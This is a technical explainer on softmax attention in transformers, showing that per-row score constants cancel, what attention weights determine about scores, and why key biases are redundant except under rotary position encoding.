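# Row constants in softmax attention: which parts of the attention scores can be identified, and what attention maps show about interaction between tokens

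## Attention scores, attention weights and the question of interaction

The transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced it for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call it the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text and revises these vectors layer by layer. Some layers process each position separately, while attention layers carry information between positions. For each position, an attention layer computes weights, which are the shares of input to take from every position in the text.

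Anyone with access to the model can read out these weights and plot them as a heatmap with almost no effort, and researchers have done so since the first paper to find out what a model does with a sentence. The interpretability study *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) starts from attention patterns because they are "the cheapest evidence" and because a reader may mistake them for the answer. How much such a map can establish about a relation between two tokens depends on how the weights are computed.

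### How a head computes its weights

An attention layer contains several heads, each a separate attention computation with its own learned matrices. Vaswani and colleagues used eight per layer. At each position i, a head multiplies the current vector by three matrices to get a query q_i, a key k_i and a value v_i. The head compares q_i with the keys of other positions, and k_i with their queries. The value v_i holds the information that position i can pass on.

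For query i and key j the head computes a score,

S_ij = q_i·k_j / √d,

where q_i·k_j is the dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and d is the head dimension, the number of entries in each vector. With d = 64, as in the original model, the head divides by 8. The reason for the division is that a dot product of two vectors with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1 has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that such large numbers would push the next step, the softmax, into a region with extremely small gradients, where a network hardly learns.

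The softmax turns the scores of one row into attention weights:

A_ij = exp(S_ij) / Σ_l exp(S_il),

with the sum running over all keys l. The exponential makes every entry positive, and the division makes the weights of a row sum to one. The head's output at position i is then the sum of the values v_j, each multiplied by its weight A_ij. So every head produces, for every text, one table of scores and one table of weights, with a row for each query and a column for each key. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that a head settles where information comes from separately from what information it moves. Queries and keys fix the weights, while the content comes from the values, and a heatmap of weights leaves open what the head carried along a heavy edge.

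A language model that produces text from left to right must not use later tokens to predict earlier ones, so many models add a causal mask. The mask sets every score with j > i to −∞ before the softmax, which makes the corresponding weight zero. Models also need a positional encoding to represent word order, since the dot product of two token vectors contains no information about the tokens' positions. Vaswani and colleagues added a vector of sines and cosines of the position to each token's vector before the first layer.

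Papers differ in what they call an attention score. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) uses the term for A_ij, the number after the softmax, and *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also refers to high attention scores where its formula adds up weights. It is worth keeping the two terms strictly separate, using "score" for S_ij, the number before the softmax, which many authors call a logit, and "weight" for A_ij.

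### From a large weight to a related pair

The appendix to Vaswani and colleagues' paper shows attention maps from the fifth of six encoder layers. Many heads put weight from the word "making" on the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase. Two heads had very sharp weights from the word "its". Vaswani and colleagues described these two heads as "apparently involved in anaphora resolution", that is, in finding the noun a pronoun refers to.

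Reading attention maps this way became routine. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) set out to replicate the method and describe its usual steps. A researcher extracts every head's attention map, draws it as a heatmap or as arcs between words, picks out the large weights and compares them with the relations a linguist would expect. In their example, a head has a large weight from "Labradoodle" to "dog", and the researcher concludes that the head captures the relation between a breed and its kind of animal.

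The inference is that if the weight from token i to token j is large, the model related token i to token j.

An attention score can be high for a reason that has nothing to do with the pair of tokens, although the usual vocabulary suggests otherwise. Vaswani and colleagues speak of a "compatibility function" of query and key, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* says the dot product measures "pairwise compatibility, or similarity". Suppose that in the Labradoodle sentence the words "the", "yesterday" and "barked" all put as much weight on "dog" as "Labradoodle" does. The map then gives information only about "dog". Someone who looks only at the weight from "Labradoodle" to "dog" cannot tell this case from one in which the weight reflects an interaction between the two words, because the number is the same in both.

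Yin, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangled Non-Local Neural Networks*, made this point for image models, where pixels take the place of tokens. They wrote that a pixel may have its own influence on all the others, although the dot product represents a pairwise relation "at first glance". In the extreme case, every pixel has the same query, so each key has the same effect on every query. They cited earlier work in which attention blocks for several image recognition tasks frequently degenerated into this.

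Language models also have such keys, called attention sinks, which receive a large weight from most queries although they carry little information. Su and colleagues report that in LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of heads, and that token may only mark the beginning of the text. One common explanation is that the weights of a row must sum to one even where no key is relevant, so the surplus goes to the sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in that 2019 language model to a shift in the scores that is the same for every query and systematically larger at the first position than at the others. Part of the cause is a learned bias, a constant vector that the model adds to every query. Disrupting that bias, or either of two other components, weakened, removed or relocated the sink.

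Attention to a start marker will mislead few people, but attention to keys with real content is harder to interpret. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) split the attention scores of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, into contributions from recognisable features at the query position and at the key position. After a sentence about Aunt Sally, the model completes "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". They argue that pointing to the model's attention to the earlier "Sally" doesn't usefully explain this, because it leaves out why the model attended there and not to some other token. They found that the heads involved combine a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles. On a multiple-choice question, the relevant heads favoured correct answers in every context, and did so more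 strongly where the context called for a choice. Each of these attention weights therefore has both a general and a specific source, and the heatmap shows only their combined result.

A real interaction can also look like noise. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a head in the same model with a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, and with the other 51 African countries the median was 0.27, so the weight depended heavily on the query. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had written Zambian features to the position of the "a". A pair (i, j) is a pair of positions that hold whatever the earlier layers have written there, so it corresponds only loosely to a pair of words. The results of Abdelhalim and colleagues also suggest that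 this link is loose, because the maps still looked linguistically structured after they had shuffled the token vectors or added noise to the scores.

A large attention weight may have no effect on the model's output, even if it accurately reflects the pair of tokens. In *Deneb-Vritra*, the weight that a head put on a name was almost uncorrelated with the effect of replacing that head's output with its average (rank correlation 0.01 across 448 heads).

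Researchers have made the same inference outside language. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers for data on gene activity in single cells, with genes as tokens, and some researchers take a large attention weight between two genes as a sign that one regulates the other. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this on experiments in which biologists had reduced the activity of one gene at a time in a line of human cells and recorded which other genes responded. Geneformer's attention ranked a responding gene above a non-responding one about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking each candidate gene by the variance of its own activity did so 88% of the time. A statistical model with three such single-gene properties reached 89.5%, and adding attention lowered this by 0.04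 percentage points, so the pairwise weights did not improve the prediction. The single-gene properties come from the laboratory measurements, so the result does not show how to divide the attention scores themselves into parts.

### Identifiable quantities and gauges

A quantity is identifiable if every description that fits the observations gives it the same value. A gauge is a change of description that does not affect anything observable.

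Heights above sea level are a familiar example of values that depend on an arbitrary zero. Switzerland measures them from a sea level at Marseille and Germany from the North Sea, and the two zero levels differ by 27 centimetres. Surveyors can measure how far a hill rises above the village at its foot, and the result is the same in both systems. The hill's height above sea level also depends on which zero is used, and neither choice is more correct. Comparing a Swiss height with a German one therefore gives an error unless the offset is corrected. When each country built half of a bridge at Laufenburg on the Rhine, the engineers knew about the offset but corrected for it with the wrong sign, which doubled the gap to 54 centimetres.

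Each row of attention scores has its own zero level in this sense. Adding a constant to a whole row does not change the softmax output, so the weights determine the differences between scores within the row but not their common level. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) describes this as one "additive gauge direction" for each query and head. Surveyors can find the offset between two height systems by carrying a measurement across the Rhine, but nobody can work out the offset between two rows from the weights.

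Sui, Zhang and Tang (2026), in *Intrinsic Interaction Geometry Controls the Low-Rank Complexity of Softmax Attention*, use "gauge" for a different freedom. One can change the coordinates of the queries and make a compensating change to the keys so that every dot product stays the same. This leaves both the scores and the weights unchanged, so it doesn't affect what a heatmap shows. They also separate the scores into three parts. Row constants cancel in the softmax. Terms that depend only on the key do affect the weights, acting as "positive base weights", one per key and shared by all rows, but they carry no information about which query goes with which key. The remainder, which they call the visible interaction, is the only part that depends on the particular query-key pair.

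### Three queries and three keys

Take a head with three queries, three keys and no mask. Each cell gives the score and then the weight, rounded to three places.

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 5.5 → 0.954 | 2 → 0.029 | 1.5 → 0.017 |
| Query 2 | 2 → 0.909 | −1 → 0.045 | −1 → 0.045 |
| Query 3 | 7.5 → 0.821 | 5 → 0.067 | 5.5 → 0.111 |

For query 1, the exponentials of the scores are about 244.7, 7.4 and 4.5. Dividing each by their sum, about 256.6, gives the weights of the row.

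Equal scores can lead to very different weights for different queries. The score is 5.5 both for query 1 and key 1 and for query 3 and key 3, but the weight is 0.954 for the first pair and 0.111 for the second. The highest score in the table, 7.5, is for query 3 and key 1, yet its weight is the lowest in the first column.

On a heatmap, the first column would be dark and the rest almost white. A researcher who followed the usual steps would draw three heavy arcs, all ending at key 1, and might report that query 1 has the closest relation to it. But key 1 has the largest weight in every row, as it would if it were a sink. Query 3 puts a weight of 0.111 on key 3, more than twice as much as query 2 does and more than six times as much as query 1, but a search for heavy edges would miss that cell. Which of the nine cells, if any, is evidence that a particular query and key belong together?

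## Why a row constant changes nothing, and what the weights determine

The attention weights determine the differences between scores within a row, but they leave the row's zero level arbitrary. Knowing this helps in deciding which of the nine cells shows that a query and a key belong together. Both parts of the claim have short proofs.

### Adding a constant to a row

Pick a number c_i for query i and add it to every score in row i. Since exp(S_ij + c_i) = exp(c_i)·exp(S_ij), the new weight is

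A′_ij = exp(c_i)·exp(S_ij) / Σ_l exp(c_i)·exp(S_il) = A_ij.

The factor exp(c_i) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels and the attention weights stay the same. The constant can be any size and can differ between queries. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, so it also stays the same, as does everything that later layers compute from it.

Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, also write the weight in a form where this is obvious. Dividing numerator and denominator by exp(S_ij) gives

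A_ij = 1 / Σ_l exp(S_il − S_ij),

which contains only differences from S_ij. For query 3 and key 3 in the example, the differences are 7.5 − 5.5 = 2, 5 − 5.5 = −0.5 and 0. Their exponentials add up to about 9.0, and 1/9.0 is the weight of 0.111 in the table.

Most attention software uses the fact that subtracting a constant from a row of scores does not change the weights. The exponential of 90 is too large for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the software first subtracts each row's largest score from every score in that row. The largest score is then 0, so no exponential can overflow.

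### From the weights back to score differences

The converse takes one more line. Two weights in the same row have the same denominator, so it drops out of their ratio:

log(A_ij / A_il) = S_ij − S_il.

Now suppose that a second table S′ gives the same weights as S. Then S′_ij − S′_il = S_ij − S_il for every pair of keys j and l, which rearranges to S′_ij − S_ij = S′_il − S_il. The two tables therefore differ by the same amount, a row constant, at every key in row i. This requires finite scores and the same unmasked cells in both tables.

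In the example, query 3 has weights of 0.821 and 0.111 on keys 1 and 3. The logarithm of their ratio is 2.0, which is the difference between the two scores, 7.5 and 5.5. Someone who had only the heatmap could recover this difference but could not tell whether the scores were 7.5 and 5.5 or 2 and 0.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proves both directions this way in a lemma. Sui and colleagues (August 2026) state the result for whole tables: two score tables give the same weights if and only if one equals the other plus a constant for each row.

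*Geometric Attention*, which Luis Rosario Freytes posted in January 2026 and has since rewritten as *Architecture Before the Formula*, separates two steps that the softmax combines. The first produces a kernel, which is a table of positive numbers, and the second divides each row by its sum to get the weights. Multiplying a row of the kernel by a positive factor doesn't change the weights, whatever function produced the kernel. If that function is the exponential, multiplying row i by exp(c_i) is equivalent to adding c_i to every score in that row.

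Rosario Freytes also lets the kernel include a positive prior factor Γ_ij for each cell and a temperature τ that divides the scores. The weights are then the softmax of S_ij/τ + log Γ_ij, so the log ratio recovers differences in this full exponent. If a model adds a bonus for nearby keys to the dot product, the weights determine differences in the sum, and finding out how much came from the bonus requires looking inside the model.

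### Log weights as scores

The softmax denominator for row i, Z_i, is the sum of the exponentials of that row's scores. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives log A_ij = S_ij − log Z_i. The log weights therefore differ from the original scores only by the row constant log Z_i, and using them as scores produces the same attention weights.

Subtracting the row mean from both tables removes the difference, because log Z_i is the same for every key:

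S_ij − mean_l S_il = log A_ij − mean_l log A_il.

The left side is the row-centred score. Lee (2026), in *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention*, calls it the energy field and points out that we can calculate it either from queries and keys or from the weights. The next table shows the calculation from the weights for the running example. Each cell gives the log weight, followed by the log weight minus the row mean, which is listed in the last column.

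| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Key 3 | Mean log weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | −0.047 → 2.5 | −3.547 → −1 | −4.047 → −1.5 | −2.547 |
| Query 2 | −0.095 → 2 | −3.095 → −1 | −3.095 → −1 | −2.095 |
| Query 3 | −0.197 → 1.5 | −2.697 → −1 | −2.197 → −0.5 | −1.697 |

Subtracting each row's mean from the raw scores gives the same nine numbers. The row means are 3, 0 and 6, so the first row, (5.5, 2, 1.5), becomes (2.5, −1, −1.5).

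Applying the softmax to the row-centred scores returns the weights, so the two tables contain the same information. Lee calls the transformation invertible, which is true of the step between weights and row-centred scores. The step from raw to row-centred scores has no inverse, since the original row means of 3, 0 and 6 can't be recovered from the result. Sui and colleagues describe the row-centred log weights as a complete representative, meaning that two score tables give the same weights exactly when their row-centred versions agree. Subtracting the first key's score or the highest score in the row, instead of the mean, would preserve the same information.

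When scores are centred by subtracting their row's mean, the exponential of a centred score is the weight divided by the geometric mean of the weights in its row. Lee measured these scores in a head of LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small open language model, on 256 tokens of Dickens. The average was about 6.1 at the first position, where the attention sink is. A score of 6.1 corresponds to a weight about 450 times the row's geometric mean. On the diagonal, where a token attends to itself, the average was about 1.5, which corresponds to 4.5 times the geometric mean.

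### Scores from different rows

Scores and weights match poorly in the example because the rows have different levels. The score of 5.5 for query 3 and key 3 gives a weight of 0.111, while the score of 2 for query 2 and key 1 gives 0.909. The weight is exp(S_ij − log Z_i), and log Z_i is about 7.7 in row 3 but only 2.1 in row 2. The score of 5.5 is therefore 2.2 below the level of its row, while the score of 2 is only 0.1 below.

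The weights don't determine which of two scores in different rows is higher. Adding 10 to every score of query 2 turns them into 12, 9 and 9, the three highest scores in the table, and the heatmap stays the same. A list of the strongest cells by raw score therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of row constants. In the original table, the four highest scores are 7.5, 5.5, 5.5 and 5, and three of them belong to query 3. In the row-centred table, the three highest are 2.5, 2 and 1.5, all for key 1. The same problem affects any threshold applied to raw scores across a whole table, and any correlation between raw scores and another property of the pairs.

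Lee gives a reason to expect large row constants in practice: a query with a large norm (a long vector) produces high dot products with all keys, including irrelevant ones. Row centring does remove this baseline, but a longer query also widens the gaps between scores, and centring doesn't change those. Doubling the length of query 1 doubles its scores to 11, 4 and 3. The row mean rises from 3 to 6, which doesn't affect the weights because the zero level of a row is arbitrary. The gaps between the scores also double, which raises the weight on key 1 from 0.954 to 0.999. Menary and colleagues show that the weights become equal as the scaling factor approaches zero, and that all the weight moves to the key with the highest score as the factor grows.

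### How many numbers the weights determine

Without a mask, a text of n tokens has n² scores. Adding a constant to every score in a row doesn't change the weights, so the weights determine only n² − n = n(n − 1) independent numbers. Counting the weights directly gives the same result, because there are n² of them and each of the n rows must sum to one. The weights must also be positive, but there are no other restrictions, since any table of positive numbers whose rows sum to one is the row-wise softmax of its own logarithms.

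In the example, the weights determine six of the nine numbers and lose three. With 256 tokens, they determine 65,280 of 65,536 numbers and lose 256, or 0.4%. Even this small share can account for much of the variation in a score table. The nine scores in the example have a mean of 3, and their squared deviations from it add up to 73. Differences between the row means contribute 54 of this total, so 74% of the variance in the raw scores has no effect on attention.

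A given head cannot produce every score table, because its scores are dot products of vectors with only d entries. A table of such dot products has rank at most d, where rank is the largest number of linearly independent rows, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Since the row constants are free, we need to know whether changing them could greatly raise or lower a table's rank.

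In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) studied how row constants affect the rank of a score table for the softmax that turns a language model's final scores into next-token probabilities. Each row of the table is a context, each column is a token in the vocabulary, and each score is the dot product of a context vector and a token vector. They first proved the equivalence above for this softmax: a score table produces the correct probabilities exactly when it equals the table of log probabilities with some constant added to each row. They then proved that the ranks of any two such tables differ by at most one.

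After the shift, each row is an old row plus a multiple of the row (1, 1, …, 1). Every new row is therefore a linear combination of the old rows and this extra row, so the rank rises by at most one. Subtracting the same constants recovers the old table, so by the same argument the rank falls by at most one.

Yang and colleagues needed this result because a model with short vectors might otherwise match true log probabilities of high rank by choosing convenient row constants. The constants can reduce the dimension the model needs by at most one, so a model whose dimension d is less than the rank minus one must get the probabilities wrong in some context. They argued that this happens with natural language, since d is in the hundreds and the rank could approach the size of the vocabulary, around 100,000. The rank theorem holds whether or not they are right about natural language.

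In attention, row-centred scores therefore have rank at most d + 1, a bound that Lee also derives. The same bound holds for the log weights. For a head with d = 64 and no mask, the log weights have rank at most 65 however long the text is, although the weights can have a much higher rank. In the running example, the raw scores have rank 3, but the row-centred scores have rank 2 because the centred rows of queries 1 and 3 add up to twice the centred row of query 2.

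Knowing d is not enough to determine the row constants. Adding the same vector a to every key, as a key bias does, adds q_i·a/√d to every score in row i, and the new scores are still dot products between vectors with d entries.

### What training can adjust

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures the model's errors, by following its gradient, the list of its derivatives. The loss depends on the scores of a row only through the weights, so adding a constant c to the row leaves it unchanged. Its derivative with respect to c is therefore zero, and by the chain rule that derivative is the sum of the derivatives with respect to the individual scores:

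Σ_j ∂L/∂S_ij = 0.

One can also see this from the derivative of the softmax, which Menary and colleagues give as ∂A_ij/∂S_il = A_ij(δ_jl − A_il), where δ_jl is 1 if j = l and 0 otherwise. Write g_ij for the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight A_ij. Then

∂L/∂S_ij = A_ij(g_ij − Σ_l A_il g_il).

The derivative for each score is its weight times the difference between its own g and the row's weighted average of g. These derivatives always add up to zero across the row. Suppose that more weight on key 3 would help query 3, so that g is −1 for key 3 and 0 for the other two. The derivatives for the three scores are then 0.0913, 0.0075 and −0.0988. A gradient descent step raises the third score and lowers the other two, leaving the mean of the row unchanged.

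The loss also has zero curvature in this direction, so second derivatives give no information about the constant either. *Weak-Driven Learning* (2026) shows this for output scores, in a method that trains on a mixture of the scores of a weak and a strong model. A uniform shift in either model's scores leaves the prediction unchanged, so such shifts can appear after training without benefiting the model.

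Training can also change the row constants inside an attention head, even though the loss has no gradient with respect to them. It adjusts the matrices that produce queries and keys, and every row of every text uses the same matrices, so a step that improves the differences between scores in one row will usually change the row constants too.

The row constants a model ends up with may have nothing to do with the data. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) analyses a network with one attention head that learns to copy the previous token. In its theory, the score table has a uniform part, the same number in every cell, and a copying part. Under a softmax, only weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, acts on the uniform part, and it drives that part to zero. The paper compares this with linear attention, which omits the softmax and uses the scores, divided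 by the length of the text, directly as weights. There the uniform part affects the output, and it grows once the network has enough training data. The network is much simpler than a language model, but the comparison isolates the role of normalisation. It also suggests caution in interpreting a trained head's average score, which may reflect weight decay or the history of training.

Just as adding a constant to a row of scores leaves the weights unchanged, an incoming gradient g that is the same for every key produces no gradient on the scores. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026), a study of diffusion transformers with up to 1,000 layers, considers the case where all value vectors become equal. The head's output is then the same for any weights, so g is the same for every key and equals its weighted average, which makes every score derivative zero. The queries and keys therefore receive no gradient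 from that head, but the matrix that processes the head's output still does.

A program that approximates the softmax can violate the zero-sum rule by accident. In *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention*, Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski (2026) replaced the exponential with a coarse approximation built from a few grid points between the lowest and highest score of each row. With an exact softmax, a program can treat the row maximum as a fixed number when it computes gradients, because its contribution cancels. When they treated the highest and lowest scores as fixed in their approximation, the outputs stayed the same, but the derivatives no longer summed to zero. Training went normally for 25 to 30 million tokens and then diverged. The final loss was 0.65 to 3.07 nats per token higher than with correct gradients (a loss 0.69 nats higher means that the model gives the right token,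 on average, about half the probability). Forcing the derivatives to sum to zero did not fix the training, so the failure came from the missing gradient terms and not just from changes to the row constant. The sum is still a useful check, since a value well away from zero means the gradient is wrong.

### Masked cells, zeros and rounding

Computing weights from scores works in practice, but recovering score differences from weights can fail, because the log ratio needs two positive weights and a masked cell has a weight of zero. As Lee notes, the query and key at a masked cell still have a dot product, but its value doesn't affect the weights. The proof still works for the unmasked cells of each row if both tables have the same mask. In a causal model, the first query attends only to its own position, so its one unmasked weight is 1 whatever the score is. Sui and colleagues assume finite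 scores on the same cells in every row, which excludes a full causal mask, so for GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 they study blocks of queries that can all attend to the same earlier keys.

Some weights are zero only because of rounding. In exact arithmetic a finite score always gives a positive weight, but computers round very small numbers to zero, which is called underflow. With 32-bit numbers this happens when a score is about 104 below the highest in its row, or about 87 below on hardware that discards the very smallest numbers. With 16-bit half precision it happens at about 17 below. In half precision, scores 20 and 40 below the maximum therefore both get a weight of zero, and the difference between them can't be recovered from the weights.

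Zhu and colleagues' approximation loses information by design. One version rounds each score to the nearest of five levels, spaced 1.5 apart from the row maximum downwards, and gives zero weight to any key whose score is more than 6 below the maximum. Keys with scores 3 and 3.5 below the maximum therefore get the same weight. Adding a constant to a row still leaves the weights unchanged, because the levels move with the maximum, but score tables that differ by more than row constants can now also give identical weights.

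Ordinary rounding causes a milder error of the same kind. Query 1 has weights of 0.954 and 0.017 on keys 1 and 3, and their scores differ by 4. If the weights are rounded to 0.95 and 0.02, the log ratio is 3.86. Rounding to a fixed number of decimal places tends to cause the largest errors in the logs of the smallest weights. Row centring spreads these errors across the row, because it subtracts the mean of all the log weights from each one. If even one weight underflows to zero, its log is negative infinity and the row has no finite mean. Anyone with access to the model can avoid these rounding problems by recording the scores before the softmax and centring those.

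## Finding the terms that cancel in a model's score formula

Someone who knows a model's score formula can often find the row constants without running the model. The formula is usually a sum of products of vectors, biases and position terms, and some terms in this sum are the same for every key in a row.

We first multiply out the score until it is a plain sum, then check whether each term changes with the key when the query is fixed, and with the query when the key is fixed. A term that doesn't change with the key is a row constant, so the softmax removes it and we can strike it out. Terms that depend only on the key stay, and so do terms that depend on both.

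A term that depends only on the query cancels if it is added to the score. If it multiplies the score, as the length of the query vector does, it changes the weights. A term that contains nothing about the token at the key's position can still depend on the key through the position itself, and then it does not cancel.

### Query and key biases

In many models a head computes its queries and keys with learned biases: q_i = W_q x_i + b_q and k_j = W_k x_j + b_k, where x_i is the vector at position i and the biases b_q and b_k are the same for every token. The attention formula of Vaswani and colleagues has no biases, but Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020), in *Multi-Head Attention*, pointed out that several widely used implementations add them, including the original code of the language model BERT. Multiplying out the dot product gives four terms:

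q_i·k_j = W_q x_i·W_k x_j + b_q·W_k x_j + W_q x_i·b_k + b_q·b_k.

The first term depends on both the query and the key, the second only on the key, and the third only on the query. The fourth is the same in every cell. The two terms containing b_k add up to q_i·b_k, which is constant along row i, so they cancel in the softmax. Dividing by √d doesn't change this. Cordonnier and colleagues called the first term "context" and the second "content", and concluded that the key bias can always be disabled without consequence. This is not always true, because of position encoding.

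Adding the same vector to every key therefore doesn't change the attention weights, but adding the same vector to every query does. The dot product is symmetric in queries and keys, but the softmax normalises only over the keys. Adding a vector a to every query adds a·k_j to every score in column j, and this term doesn't cancel because it varies along each row.

Suppose a change to the query bias adds 3 to every score of key 3 in the table of three queries and three keys. The weight on key 3 rises from 0.017 to 0.263 for query 1, from 0.045 to 0.488 for query 2, and from 0.111 to 0.715 for query 3.

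The gradients show the same asymmetry. The gradient for b_k sums a contribution from each row i, equal to q_i/√d times the sum of that row's score derivatives. Those derivatives add up to zero in every row, so the gradient for b_k is zero. In a model of this kind, the loss gradient never changes the key bias, and the bias's value after training comes from its starting value, weight decay and rounding. *Deep learning for pedestrians* (2025), which derives the gradients of a transformer in matrix form, also identifies the key bias as the only redundant bias.

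A model without biases can still have query-only and key-only terms in its scores. Menary and colleagues leave biases out of their formulas because the softmax cancels some of the resulting terms and a constant direction in x can reproduce the others. If every token vector contains the same component u, so that x_i = u + x′_i, then W_q u acts as a query bias and W_k u as a key bias. The term W_q x_i·W_k x_j, which the expansion labels as depending on both query and key, can therefore contain query-only and key-only parts. Crossing out terms by inspection removes only the row constants that appear as separate terms in the formula, and there may be more.

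### Replacing the biases of trained models

In *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (2023), Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür proved again that the key bias is redundant, and credited Cordonnier and colleagues with reporting this independently. They then tested it on trained base and large versions of the language models RoBERTa and BART, overwriting one kind of bias in every attention module with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5. They ran the first 100 sentences of Wikipedia's article on machine learning through the original and altered models and compared the last layer's output vectors.

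Whatever new values the key biases were given, all entries of these vectors agreed to within 10^-4 in RoBERTa-base and 10^-5 in the other three models. With random query biases, some entries in RoBERTa-base changed by more than 10. Rounding explains the small differences for key biases. In the paper's calculation, even the softmax of (0.1, 0.2) and that of (5.1, 5.2), which are equal in theory, match only to about 10^-9 in PyTorch, and such errors recur over hundreds of dimensions and many layers in a large model.

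They also measured the accuracy of models based on RoBERTa-large on three language tasks, after setting one kind of bias to random values in [−5, 5]. The tasks were to classify a sentence as positive or negative (SST-2), to determine whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and to determine whether two questions mean the same thing (QQP).

| Task | Original | Random key biases | Random query biases | Random value biases |
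|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.9644 | 0.9644 | 0.7007 | 0.4908 |
| MNLI | 0.9060 | 0.9060 | 0.4101 | 0.3182 |
| QQP | 0.9214 | 0.9214 | 0.6434 | 0.3682 |

The column for key biases matches the original to four decimal places. Value biases do the most damage because the weights in each row sum to one, so a vector added to all values is added unchanged to the head's output, whatever the weights are.

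Random query biases of this size add a large, arbitrary key-only term to every head, so the resulting drop shows that the model is sensitive to such terms but doesn't measure how much the trained query biases contributed. Setting the query biases to zero is a better test of their contribution. This changed some entries of the final vectors by more than 1 in three of the four models and by between 0.1 and 1 in RoBERTa-large, so the trained query biases do have an effect, though Namazifar and colleagues did not report task accuracy for this case.

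Training without key biases from the start made no statistically significant difference either. After 50,000 steps, averaged over three random seeds for each model, GPT-2 small had a test loss of 2.9251 with key biases and 2.9250 without them, and RoBERTa-base had 5.8890 and 5.8909. Freezing the key biases has a small practical benefit in BitFit, a method that adapts a trained model to a new task by adjusting only its biases. For BART-large, it cut the number of trainable parameters by 11.1%, and the model's summaries scored the same.

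The models in these experiments, RoBERTa, BART and GPT-2, add a position vector to each token's vector before the first layer and do not rotate their queries and keys. Position is therefore already part of x_j, and the four-term expansion applies unchanged.

### Why rotary encoding keeps the key bias

Many language models now use rotary position encoding (RoPE) by default. A head that uses it splits the d entries of each query and key into d/2 pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own rate, and in a common setting the rates range from about one radian per token to 1/10,000 of a radian per token.

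Write R(p) for the rotation at position p. Turning the query by its own position and the key by its own gives the same dot product as leaving the query alone and turning the key by the difference, because R(i)ᵀR(j) = R(j − i). *RoPE attention is an exact forward-pass gradient step with softmax intact* (2026) writes this out for a head with biases. The score, before the division by √d, is

q_i·R(j − i)k_j.

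Substituting k_j = W_k x_j + b_k into the score gives the term q_i·R(j − i)b_k. The head rotates the bias by a different angle for each key, so this term varies with j and does not cancel, unlike the term q_i·b_k in the score without rotation.

A head whose queries and keys have just two entries shows the effect. Suppose the rotation is 60 degrees per token and, before rotation, the query is (1, 0) and every key equals the key bias, (4, 0). Without the division by √d, the score is 4 at distance 0, 2 at distance 1, −2 at distance 2 and −4 at distance 3. A query at position 4 then has weights of about 0.879 on itself, 0.119 on position 3, 0.002 on position 2 and almost nothing on position 1. Without the rotation, all four scores would be 4 and all four weights would be 0.25.

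The rotation affects the other terms of the expansion as well:

| Term | Without rotation | With rotation |
|---|---|---|
| W_q x_i·W_k x_j | depends on query and key | depends on query, key and distance |
| b_q·W_k x_j | key-only | depends on key and distance |
| W_q x_i·b_k | query-only, cancels | depends on query and distance |
| b_q·b_k | same everywhere, cancels | depends on distance |

So the query bias no longer gives a key-only term, and the product of the two biases, which previously had no effect, becomes a fixed preference for certain distances. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) does this expansion for Pythia, a family of open models with both biases and rotary encoding, where the key-bias term also still contains the rotation. Pythia rotates only a quarter of each head's entries, and the key bias cancels as usual in the rest.

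A bias added to the keys after the rotation cancels, because it is the same vector for every key, but a bias added before the rotation generally does not. How much the earlier bias changes the scores within a row depends on how fast its pair of dimensions rotates. Over 1,000 tokens the slowest pair turns by only a tenth of a radian, so the contribution of a bias in that pair changes by at most about a tenth of its full size. In a fast pair, the contribution goes from its highest to its lowest value within a few tokens.

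### Large biases in the Qwen models

Qwen, Alibaba's family of open language models, combines rotary encoding with biases on queries, keys and values. According to *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), the biases are meant to help the models handle texts longer than those in training. The paper reports entries as large as 402 in the key biases of the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Quantisation saves memory by storing numbers with fewer bits, so a few huge entries stretch the range that the stored numbers must cover, and the others lose precision. One remedy is to quantise the keys before adding the bias. Some software also preserves precision by subtracting the mean of the rotated keys from every key. This doesn't change the attention weights, because it removes the same vector from every key after the rotation.

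A key bias of 402 would have no effect on the attention weights in a model like RoBERTa. It can affect them in Qwen, but how much depends on more than its size, because a bias entry in a slowly rotating pair adds nearly a row constant to the scores over short distances.

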